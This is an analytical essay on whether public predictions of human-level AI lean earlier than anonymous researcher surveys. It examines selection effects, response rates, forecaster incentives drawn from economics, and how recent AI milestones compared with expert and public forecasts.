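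Grace considered whether the distribution of the two groups' answers could settle the question, and judged that all three explanations roughly fitted the data. If AGI researchers were overconfident, they might give a fixed fraction of the waiting time another researcher would give. This fits fairly well. AI Impacts reports that the difference between the groups grows from about five years among the earliest predictions to at least 60 among the latest, as it would if AGI researchers said 5 years where others would say 10, and 60 where others would say 120. Selection would produce a similar pattern, because if AGI researchers were the more optimistic half of all AI researchers, their answers would also lack the very late dates.

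AI Impacts treated the 18-year gap as a rough upper limit on the selection effect between the two groups, because most other likely causes would also make AGI researchers' dates earlier. It acknowledged one exception, expertise. If working on AGI teaches people how hard it is, their experience would make their dates later and hide part of the selection effect, which could then be larger than 18 years.

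It is also unclear how much the difference has to do with speaking in public, because most of these researchers may have been responding to Kruel instead of volunteering a date. If so, the comparison between the fields is fairer, since he asked them much the same questions at about the same time. But the difference is then between two kinds of researcher, and it also appears when someone asks them for a date, as in Kruel's own results, where the two medians were 31 years apart.

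### The two who gave their names

A better test would ask one group of people for their dates and then see who was willing to be quoted. *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018) came close to this. The technology writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent figures in AI, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, and asked each for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Five declined to guess. Only two of the other 18 let him print their names beside their dates. Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200.

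Those two dates were the earliest and latest of all 18. If willingness to be named were unrelated to the date, the chance of this would be 1 in 153. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because other patterns, such as the two earliest dates, would have seemed just as striking. Kurzweil had also given his date publicly many times before, so anonymity would not have kept it private. Still, we would expect this pattern if people speak up when their views are unusual.

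In this book, the midpoint of the two named dates is about 2114, later than the 2093 median of the 16 anonymous ones, so the book doesn't support the idea that speakers lean early. Two people are far too few to show that speakers lean late either. But anyone who relied on the named predictions would have misjudged the group's view, because one was 2029, 64 years before the anonymous median, and the other was 2200, 107 years after it.

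Ford reported only the mean of the 18 dates, which he correctly gave as 2099. He called it pessimistic compared with other surveys, most of which had results between 2040 and 2050. Those results were mostly medians, but the comparison holds because the median of Ford's list is 2093. This group of very prominent people, answering mostly in private in 2018, gave much later dates than ordinary researchers did in surveys, so prominence alone does not make people expect AI soon.

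The five who declined could change the median considerably. For the whole group of 23, it would be 2118 if all five had named very late dates and 2068 if they had all named very early ones. That 50-year range remains even though nearly four-fifths of the people Ford asked answered.

### Who answers surveys?

Most surveys of AI researchers get answers from a much smaller share. AI Impacts nevertheless expected them to suffer much less than public statements from the first two kinds of selection, for six reasons:

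- People who receive a questionnaire are expected to answer it, so they need no special reason to do so.
- An organiser can check whether the survey also records people who say that AI will *not* arrive by some date.
- People mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions, and one decision covers many questions.
- Answering costs little, so people with no message to promote will do it for other reasons, such as payment.
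- Answers are usually anonymous, which makes a survey unattractive to anyone who wants to be known for a view.
- A much larger share of people answer surveys than volunteer predictions.

These reasons fit the 2023 ESPAI well. Grace and colleagues estimated that the paid questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so few can have skipped the date questions out of dislike. They fit other surveys less well. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers, according to Murphy and colleagues. People who do this regularly must care about the subject. The AGI-09 survey, which supplies one of the few usable rows in AI Impacts' matching table, was not anonymous, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

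The next table gives response rates for some of the surveys. The 2019 figures come from AI Impacts, and the first five rows come from Müller and Bostrom, who ran four of those surveys.

| People surveyed | Response rate | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI conference participants, 2012 | 65% | 2040 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference participants, 2012 | 49% | 2048 |
| FHI conference participants, 2011 | 41% | 2050 |
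| Top 100 AI researchers, 2013 | 29% | 2050 |
| Greek AI association members, 2013 | 10% | 2050 |
| Authors at two AI conferences, 2019 | 20% | 2059 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 17% | 2060 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 15% | 2047 |

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, and the two with the highest response rates also gave the earliest dates. This could mean that people who are more interested in the subject give earlier dates. But both groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised, so they may have responded more because they knew who was asking. People at an AGI conference would also probably give early dates whatever the response rate.

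Müller and Bostrom worried that people who found the idea confused would not answer their questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to answer it for that reason and called it "a waste of time". If many sceptics do the same, their absence makes surveys lean early, as it might with public statements.

To check, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied by sending them personal emails. Three then answered. The two from the top 100 list gave dates averaging 2025, 25 years before their group's median. The third, from the philosophy conference, gave a date several decades after that group's median. (The published differences imply either 2083 or 2103, so one of them must be a mistake.) Müller and Bostrom found no support for their worry, but acknowledged that the sample was very small. The check is also weak because 25 of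 the 28 still refused, and the people who object most to a questionnaire are the least likely to answer when pressed.

Müller and Bostrom also left out some sceptics who did reply. Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year, and the averages excluded these answers. Only seven people ticked "never" for a 50% chance, so including them would hardly change the medians in the table. For a 90% chance, 28 people did, about one in six.

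Grace and colleagues ran a larger check on the 2023 ESPAI, comparing the public records of random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

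Most of these traits had no clear connection with respondents' dates. The main exception was region. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region was known. The lower response rate in Asia implies that their true share was roughly 46%, and correcting for this would make the survey date less than a year earlier.

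This is reassuring about the traits Grace and colleagues could look up, but those did not include opinions about AI. Two professors of the same age, with the same number of citations, may disagree by fifty years about when such AI will arrive, and the one who finds the subject exciting may be more likely to reply. The team had some evidence against this, because only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the question. Even if all of these people gave the earliest dates in the survey and should not have been in the sample, removing them would move the median only from the 50th person in every hundred to the 54th. A small group of enthusiasts therefore cannot have produced the result, though a mild tendency for optimists across the whole field to reply more often could still have affected it.

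### A survey with early dates

One recent survey gives dates almost as early as the company leaders'. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of people who work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median date was 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI and 2030 for a 25% chance. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people.

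That median is 17 years before the 2050 median from LEAP's experts, who answered about two months later. The latest date any of the 59 gave for AGI was 2045, five years before LEAP's median. The definitions do not explain the gap, because LEAP's leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. One attendee would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only jobs done on a computer.

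These are answers to a set question, so the survey format by itself does not produce late dates. The difference almost certainly comes from who took part. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to spend their careers on its dangers, and the organisers chose whom to invite. The results include only those who attended, answered and allowed publication.

A 2026 survey of 111 national security professionals shows something similar outside the AI safety community. A member of the survey team reports in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. But 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, according to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*, so they are not a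 sample of national security professionals in general.

Two surveys taken two months apart differ by 17 years, almost as much as the 22-year gap between LEAP's experts and the company leaders. So the choice of group could explain most of the 2026 gap, even if people give the same dates in public as they would in a survey.

### From the gap to the bias

Because the gap seemed to be less than a decade, AI Impacts concluded that the bias in public statements was less than a decade too. The reasoning is easier to check as a sum. Let the bias of a source be the number of years by which its median is earlier than the median of everyone in the group. Then

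gap = bias in statements − bias in surveys + effect of different questions.

The gap equals the bias in statements only if the effect of different questions and the bias in surveys are both zero or cancel out. The previous section showed that differences in the questions can shift the gap by several years in either direction. The bias in surveys matters just as much. In the invented field of 100 researchers, suppose the survey gets a 15% response rate, and people who expect AI sooner are somewhat more likely to reply: 20% of those who say 10 years, 16% of those who say 25, 13% of those who say 45 and 12% of those who say 90. On average, about eight of the 15 replies would be for 25 years or less. The survey median would be 25 years, the same as for the speakers, so the gap would be zero even though both medians were 20 years earlier than the median for the whole field.

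This example exaggerates the shift in the median because only four dates are possible, so the median has to jump from one to the next. The same response rates would probably move it less in a real survey. Still, the bias in public statements could clearly be large even when the gap is small. The gap could also overstate that bias. If busy people in industry expect AI soon and do not reply, the survey's median date will be too late.

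The overlap with Kruel's interviews may also explain why AI Impacts found a small gap, since most of the people on both sides of the comparison may have been asked for a date. If only a handful of the AI and AGI researchers in the collection named a date without Kruel asking, they could not move the medians by much, however unrepresentative they were.

AI Impacts' estimate of less than a decade also leaves out the third argument, which is about optimists entering the field. These optimists both make public statements and answer surveys, and comparing AGI researchers only with each other removes any remaining difference, so the gap doesn't measure this bias, however large it is. AI Impacts made an exception for this bias when explaining why surveys should be less biased, but then concluded that predictions in statements are probably too early by less than a decade. On its page about optimistic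 experts, it put the bias at decades. The two figures are compatible only if the smaller one covers just the bias that surveys do not share.

For the heads of AI companies, the selection effect that matters most is probably that people who expect AGI soon are much more likely to start a company to build it. Who chooses to speak probably matters less, because reporters would ask Altman or Amodei for a date whatever they believed.

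## Do speakers gain from naming striking dates?

People who publicly predict when AI will arrive can gain from naming a striking date, but there is little evidence that this leads them to give earlier dates than they believe. Researchers have studied this incentive most closely in economics, where named forecasters compete for attention every year. There, the pursuit of publicity seems to push forecasts in both directions. The same effect on AI predictions would spread the dates out without making the median earlier.

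Shading a date differs from selection because the speaker is not sincere. Suppose the head of an AI company privately gives human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2038 but tells an interviewer 2030. In print, the quote looks the same as one from an executive who believes 2030.

### What an early date can bring

An early date makes a better headline than a late one. It can also help a founder attract engineers who want to see the project finished and raise money from investors, who usually want a return within about a decade. Campaigners also have reason to prefer early dates, because a politician can ignore a danger expected in 2070. A founder who wants investment and a campaigner who wants the founder's company regulated may therefore both gain from saying 2030, so readers can infer little about a speaker's motive from the date alone.

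Speakers also risk being proved wrong if they name a date that is too early. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls twenty years "the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change", according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. Armstrong and Sotala describe a similar idea, that if AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away, researchers can take credit for working on something important and nobody can prove them wrong during their current careers.

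This assumes that speakers suffer for being wrong. A commenter on the reading group's notes pointed out that bank economists rarely suffer much from bad forecasts, because they can draw attention to their good ones. If that is also true in AI, speakers have less need to choose a date that nobody can check. Company leaders now name dates within about four years, when most of them will probably still be in the public eye, so they don't seem to be trying to avoid being checked.

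### The cluster around twenty years

Armstrong and Sotala looked for this preference in the original MIRI dataset and found that 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They called this "weak evidence" that experts favour that range, and it is even weaker evidence of the experts' reasons for doing so.

If experts were protecting their careers, the cluster should be smaller among people without careers in AI. It was slightly larger, at 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). These figures don't support the version of the idea about research careers. Bostrom's version could still be right, because journalists and amateurs may want to excite their readers.

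In the 2023 ESPAI, the median answer among people who named a number of years was also 20, even though the survey was anonymous and nobody could gain from their answer. Twenty is a convenient round number for someone who vaguely thinks that AI is a few decades away. Armstrong's coding may also have added to the cluster, because he replaced each range with its midpoint, so "10 to 30 years" became 20.

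Armstrong and Sotala were also struck by how closely 15 failed predictions resembled the rest. But a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failed predictions were bound to have fairly short horizons. Someone who said "fifty years" in 1970, for example, could not yet have been wrong.

AI Impacts found that the number of years people expected to wait for AI had changed little over the decades. This is another weak sign that they chose whatever wait suited them, but honest forecasters would also keep predicting the same wait if they discovered new difficulties as fast as they solved old ones.

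Hope is another possible motive. According to the so-called Maes-Garreau law, experts predict that AI will arrive near the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the speaker's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of it. If people were aiming for their own lifetimes, older speakers should also have named shorter waits, but in AI Impacts' edited dataset the correlation between a speaker's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

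It is easy to invent a motive for any date a speaker names. Five years could impress investors, twenty could seem neither too soon nor too distant, and fifty could sound responsible. A commenter on the reading group's notes worried about this and suggested working out which date would best serve a self-interested speaker before looking at what people say.

### What a late date can bring

AI pioneer Nils Nilsson pointed out that AI researchers remember past predictions and try hard to stay respectable, for example by concentrating on "weak AI", programs that help with particular tasks but don't match a whole human mind. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* notes that this caution could systematically make researchers' predicted dates later.

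A researcher can have an incentive to name a later date than she expects. Most of the failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala found came from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when enthusiasm and funding collapsed. Suppose a young researcher applying for a grant in 2005 privately expected human-level AI in 15 years. If she said so, a committee that remembered the winter might take her for a crank. If she said 50 years, she would sound sensible, and if AI came early, she would have been wrong along with most of her colleagues.

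Speakers can also gain from naming late dates. A firm that wants to avoid regulation, or to reassure workers whose jobs its products might replace, has reason to describe human-level AI as far off. A well-known sceptic may get invited to debates because they disagree with company leaders.

If the need for respectability were the strongest influence on speakers, they would give later dates in public than in anonymous surveys. Most comparisons have found earlier dates in public, although the gap is small and uncertain in AI Impacts' corrected figures. That doesn't rule out Nilsson's effect. Academics may push their dates later while company leaders move theirs earlier, and selection could hide either effect. Concern for respectability may also keep some researchers with early dates from speaking publicly, which would make the public record lean less early.

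### Publicity and accuracy in economics

Economic forecasts are much easier to study than AI forecasts. Many named people predict the same quantity every year, the outcome is known about a year later, and researchers know who employs each forecaster.

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who are paid partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity they bring their employers. In the model, all forecasters know the true probabilities, and those who name the right number share the publicity equally.

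Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth next year has a 20% chance of being 1%, a 60% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance of being 3%. If they care only about accuracy, they all forecast 2%. But suppose they care only about publicity, which is shared equally among those who turn out to be right. If everyone forecasts 2%, each has a 60% chance of getting one-hundredth of the attention. Someone who switches to 1% has a 20% chance of getting all of it, which is about 33 times as much on average. Others will switch too, until nobody can gain by switching, which happens when 20 people forecast 1%, 60 forecast 2% and 20 forecast 3%.

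The forecasters now appear to disagree, although they all believe the same thing. Their average forecast is still 2%, because if too many of them forecast 3%, some would do better by switching to 1%.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 growth forecasts that 129 organisations gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. The newsletter honours the most accurate forecaster at an annual dinner, while the press has little reason to embarrass the least accurate. Laster and colleagues expected industrial corporations, which use forecasts for their own planning, to stay near the consensus, and independent forecasters, who need to attract clients, to stray furthest from it.

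As predicted, independent forecasters differed more from the consensus than industrial corporations did, by an average of 0.82 percentage points compared with 0.37. Banks were near the low end, and securities firms were further from the consensus. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. Independent forecasters also had the largest errors.

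The evidence is indirect, as Laster and colleagues acknowledge, and selection could produce the same result. Economists with unusual views may be more likely to leave a bank and set up alone, and their unusual forecasts would then be sincere. Overconfidence could also explain the result, since forecasters who trust their own methods too much will stray from the consensus regardless of what their employers reward.

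### Why a contest rewards exaggeration

Real forecasters don't all have the same information. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) modeled forecasters who each combine public information with private evidence. They found that one of the two kinds of reward they studied encourages exaggeration and the other encourages caution.

Suppose public information suggests that AI is 30 years away, while one forecaster has private evidence that points to 20. If she considers both equally reliable, her honest forecast is 25 years.

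Now suppose she enters a contest in which the most accurate forecaster wins and tied winners share the prize. Her chance of being exactly right is highest at 25 years, but it changes very little near that peak, so forecasting 24 would barely reduce it. Fewer rivals make forecasts that far from the common view of 30, so she would share the prize with fewer people if she won. She therefore gains by moving a little further from the common view.

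Her rivals reason the same way, and they all keep moving their forecasts until the accuracy lost by another step would outweigh the gain from a larger share. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) gives a formula for where they stop. With very many forecasters, and private evidence as reliable as shared evidence, each puts about 62% of the weight on private evidence, compared with 50% in an honest forecast. The forecaster in the example says 23.8 years. A rival whose evidence points to 40 years says 36.2, although he believes 35.

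These exaggerations are small, but they grow in relative terms when private evidence is weak. If private evidence is a tenth as precise as public information, the honest weight is 9% and the contest weight is 27%, three times as much. AI forecasting may be closer to this case, because nobody has very good private evidence about a date decades away.

In the second case, the forecaster wants a reputation for being well informed. Her audience waits to see when AI arrives and then judges how good her private evidence was. If she says 25 years and the audience thinks she is honest, it will work out that her evidence pointed to 20. But she expects AI in 25 years, so she would look better informed if the audience thought her evidence had pointed to 25. To give that impression, she has to say 27.5, which is closer to the common view.

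A sensible audience will eventually expect this and stop taking exact numbers at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasters then give less precise information than honest ones would. In the equilibrium Marinovic and colleagues describe, a forecaster can credibly convey whether her evidence is above or below the common view, but not by how much. In the AI example, people would learn only that she expected AI sooner than most.

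### Age and anonymity

If concern for their reputations makes forecasters cautious, those who are already well known should be bolder. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont analysed two decades of year-end forecasts from *Business Week*, in which dozens of named economists predicted the following year's unemployment, national output and other figures. He found that as forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate.

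Lamont had worked for a forecasting firm for two years. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, he thought that forecasters were paid for their reputation and for bringing in clients, and were not aiming for accuracy. His results fit that view, but Marinovic and colleagues discuss another possible explanation, which is that older forecasters have more confidence in their own judgement.

An anonymous survey should help separate the two explanations, because respondents can't build a public reputation with it. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test on a survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs without publishing who made each forecast, and the results contradicted Lamont's. Stark thought a difference in method between the two surveys could lead to a theory that explained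 both sets of results.

Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that forecasters exaggerate under their own names and are honest when anonymous. Marinovic and colleagues compared the anonymous Philadelphia survey with a survey that names its forecasters, and found that the anonymous forecasts were more spread out. People in the industry also told them that forecasters often give anonymous surveys the same number they have already prepared for publication. Doing so saves work, and some forecasters may worry that the organisers would notice a difference.

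The same could happen in AI. Someone who has spent two years telling audiences that AI will arrive in 2030 may well give the same date in an anonymous survey, out of habit or conviction. A close match between public and private dates would then be weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

### Rewards that favour one direction

The contest and the concern for reputation change how widely forecasts spread but not where their middle lies, so neither explains why public dates would be earlier than survey dates. The middle shifts only if forecasters are rewarded for erring in one direction, which Marinovic and colleagues call partisan forecasting.

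The table continues the example of two forecasters whose private evidence points to 20 and 40 years. The last row assumes a reward large enough to make each name a date five years earlier than they believe.

| What the forecaster wants | Forecast if evidence points to 20 years | Forecast if evidence points to 40 years | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be honest | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| To win a contest | 23.8 | 36.2 | 30 |
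| To seem well informed to a trusting audience | 27.5 | 32.5 | 30 |
| To make AI seem near | 20 | 30 | 25 |

Partisan forecasting is well documented among stock analysts. Their employers may want business from the companies the analysts cover, or commissions from customers who trade the shares. The analysts also need the companies they cover to keep talking to them. Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that optimistic analysts have had more successful careers than equally accurate peers.

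Forecasts can also be biased when forecasters have no clients to flatter. Takatoshi Ito found in 1990 that exchange-rate forecasts leaned toward whatever outcome would benefit the forecaster's employer. He left open whether the forecasters did this deliberately or had come to believe what suited them. Laster and colleagues found little sign of a similar bias in the growth forecasts they studied, but it is harder to tell which employers would gain from higher growth than which would gain from a cheaper yen.

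Heads of AI companies resemble the stock analysts more than the contestants, because most of the obvious commercial rewards, such as investment and recruits, favour early dates. In Marinovic and colleagues' model, the bias grows with the size of the reward and with how much the forecaster knows, and it shrinks when the public is better informed. The model implies a large bias here, because company leaders have seen systems that outsiders have not, and outsiders have little to check the leaders' dates against.

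Competition might limit this bias. Research on mergers between brokerage houses suggests that analysts are less biased when more of them compete. AI companies compete fiercely, but a rival that wants to raise money has little to gain from announcing that AGI is forty years away. Pressure to be accurate would have to come from people who profit from being right about the date, such as investors betting against these companies.

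A contest over AI dates might also favour early ones, for a reason that doesn't apply to annual growth forecasts. Someone who predicts 2030 can get credit in 2030 if they are right, but would probably not live to get credit for predicting 2090. Laster and colleagues showed that the average forecast stays unbiased when high and low outcomes are equally likely, but they assumed that everyone is rewarded at the same time. If early dates are rewarded first and the press forgets those that fail, public forecasts will skew early even if nobody has a product to sell.

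Laster and colleagues also mention a "Rolodex hypothesis," named after the rotating card files that journalists used to keep. A forecaster may become the person to call for an extreme opinion and benefit whether or not the opinion proves right. The hypothesis seems to suit AI, where a date can stay unresolved for decades, but it doesn't explain why more forecasters would choose early dates than late ones, since journalists want someone to call on each side. Kurzweil and Brooks, who gave the earliest and latest dates in Ford's book, could both fill that role.

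### Industry experts and company leaders

The LEAP panel can be used to check whether people in the AI industry expect faster progress than other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of the panel's four expert groups on each forecast that clearly implied faster or slower AI progress. It made 408 comparisons, six for each of 68 forecasts.

Only 32 of the comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. At the threshold the institute used, about 20 would be significant by chance if the groups all held the same views. The extra 12 may reflect a few real differences, but the same people answered many related questions, so one chance difference could appear several times. Murphy and colleagues describe the differences between groups as "small and rarely statistically significant". Industry professionals were not notably more optimistic than the other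 groups.

Working in the AI industry therefore does not seem to make people expect much faster progress, so the leaders are probably not just repeating the industry's common view when they name dates in public. They may be unusually optimistic, they may know something that most of the industry does not, or they may be naming earlier dates than they believe.

LEAP cannot show which of these is true. Only 20 of its 76 industry members work at the leading AI companies, so a difference between them and the other 56 could easily go unnoticed in the group's results. Even if all 20 expected faster progress than the rest, the group's median would fall about a third of the way through the other 56 members, ranked from fastest to slowest, instead of halfway. A statistical test on groups this small might well miss a shift of that size.

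Even a clear result for those 20 people would be weak evidence about motive, since none of them need be an executive, and an engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't have to persuade investors. If the engineers expected AGI much later than their chief executives say, the executives might be exaggerating, or they might sincerely disagree with their staff, as founders often do. If the engineers gave the same early dates, the executives would more plausibly be sincere, but both groups could have persuaded themselves of something that suits their employer, as Ito's currency forecasters may have done.

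## Which source has come closer to what happened?

So far, prominent public statements have mostly been too early, while surveys have put some of the biggest recent advances too late. This evidence comes from predicted dates that have already passed and from both sources' predictions of smaller steps toward human-level AI. AI Impacts treated survey dates as the less biased of the two and measured public statements against them, which makes sense only if surveys come closer to the truth. Nobody can check that directly until human-level AI arrives, and the gap between the two sources doesn't show which one is wrong.

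### Dates that have already passed

All six early public statements in AI Impacts' dataset gave arrival dates before 2010, and all six were wrong. Herbert Simon's twenty-year prediction, for example, expired in 1980. Michie's 1972 poll was more accurate. Of its 63 answers, 37 have proved too early, but the other 26 were "more than 50 years", which was right.

Later events cannot reverse this result, because if human-level AI arrives after both predicted dates, the later date will have the smaller error. If it arrives in 2030, for example, Simon will have been 50 years too early and the poll's median respondent eight years too early.

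However, this test automatically favours late dates. Someone who predicted in 1972 that human-level AI would arrive in the year 3000 would also look more accurate than Simon today, and would continue to until human-level AI arrived. Until then, only predictions that were too early can be proved wrong, so the source with earlier dates looks worse whether or not it is.

The median dates in AI Impacts' 2015 comparison can't be checked yet, because the earliest from either source is 2030, for statements by futurists. Even if a median date passes without AI arriving, the forecaster may not have made a mistake, since someone who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by some year also gives it a 50% chance of not arriving by then.

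### Two Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving one by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

It happened about a year later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that an internal AI system had found a case in which the standard equations for fluid flow break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

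OpenAI's staff helped by moving agents over from other problems and passing useful ideas between groups of agents. The proof also owes a lot to a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Even so, the AI did far more than provide the substantial assistance that the experts were forecasting.

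The second problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code and that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. The Clay Institute is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). This does not affect the forecast, which was only about solving a problem.

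Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt by Claude at the same problem. A forecaster who took that failure to mean a solution was far off would have been badly wrong.

The LEAP experts gave more than an even chance to something that did happen, but it happened sooner than they expected. If a 60% chance is spread over 15 years so that each year has the same chance, that chance is about 6% (1 minus the fifteenth root of 0.4). For an expert who said 81%, it is about 10%. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year a lower chance than that. One early success could be luck, but two problems were solved within eleven weeks.

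In 2024 Aidan McLau publicly gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and jessicata marked this prediction as false. The median expert also gave a 60% chance to almost the same event, but with a deadline 15 years later.

Which forecast was better depends on how they are scored. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores zero and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The experts score 0.16 and McLau scores 0.36, which is worse than a 50% forecast. But McLau's deadline was only eight months too early. If the experts' 60% is spread evenly as before, they gave a 50% chance by about 2037, more than ten years too late. A yes-or-no question with a distant deadline can therefore make cautious forecasters look accurate even when their dates are far off.

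### Milestones in the 2023 ESPAI

The ESPAI respondents also expected solving a Millennium Prize problem to take AI much longer than it did. Grace and colleagues asked them when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, counting a task as feasible once a leading lab could build a system for it in less than a year. Respondents gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Solving a Millennium Prize problem was almost certainly one of the six, because the chart of results puts it among the latest milestones, alongside replacing surgeons. If so, AI solved one at least seven years earlier than respondents expected.

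Two easier milestones also seem to have arrived sooner than survey respondents expected. Respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model by itself. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early 2026 AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, with some flaws. Either is a bigger job than a payment site. The evidence for fine-tuning is that by the end of 2025 AI had scored above the human baseline on most of a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning an older language model.

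These respondents were not always too cautious, though. Of the 18 tasks that researchers had also dated in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023, so the 2023 respondents thought their predecessors had been too optimistic about most of the tasks. The 2023 respondents may have been wrong about some of these tasks. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 even if AI could already do it, and any future date for such a task was too late.

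### How long a software task can AI do?

In spring 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can do with 80% reliability. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The public's median forecast for December was 3 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so this model had already passed it.

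84% of the rise that experts expected over eight months happened within 18 days. This slightly exaggerates how fast AI was improving. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, so Mythos probably existed when the survey opened or soon afterwards.

The same experts gave an even chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Eight hours is about 2.6 times the May figure, or 1.4 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in late October 2026. Cotra puts the pace from 2019 to 2025 at slightly less than two doublings a year. With a doubling time of seven months, AI would reach eight hours in February 2027. Both dates are about three years before the experts' date and about a year before the superforecasters'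 date of 2028.

This is an extrapolation from May, not a measurement, but two independent analyses suggest it is reasonable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the figures for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, however, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, and the step from three hours to eight is outside that range.

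*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis was done. The horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true May horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.1 hours.

The forecast may also become harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November, and the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Changing the tasks can change the figure for the same model, so a fair score has to use the version the panellists were forecasting.

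Some public forecasts have put AI progress too early and others too late. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate was already about 12 hours, up from about five when she made the forecast. She concluded that she had been much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

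Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, and the evidence is mixed. The 12-hour estimate suggests that this came true months early at 50% reliability, although the uncertainty range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 80% reliability, the May figure was less than half of the eight hours he predicted.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

Epoch AI did the fullest check of recent survey answers. It compared actual results with the median forecasts of the 421 people who predicted AI progress in 2025.

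| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software issues | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer-use tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
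| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

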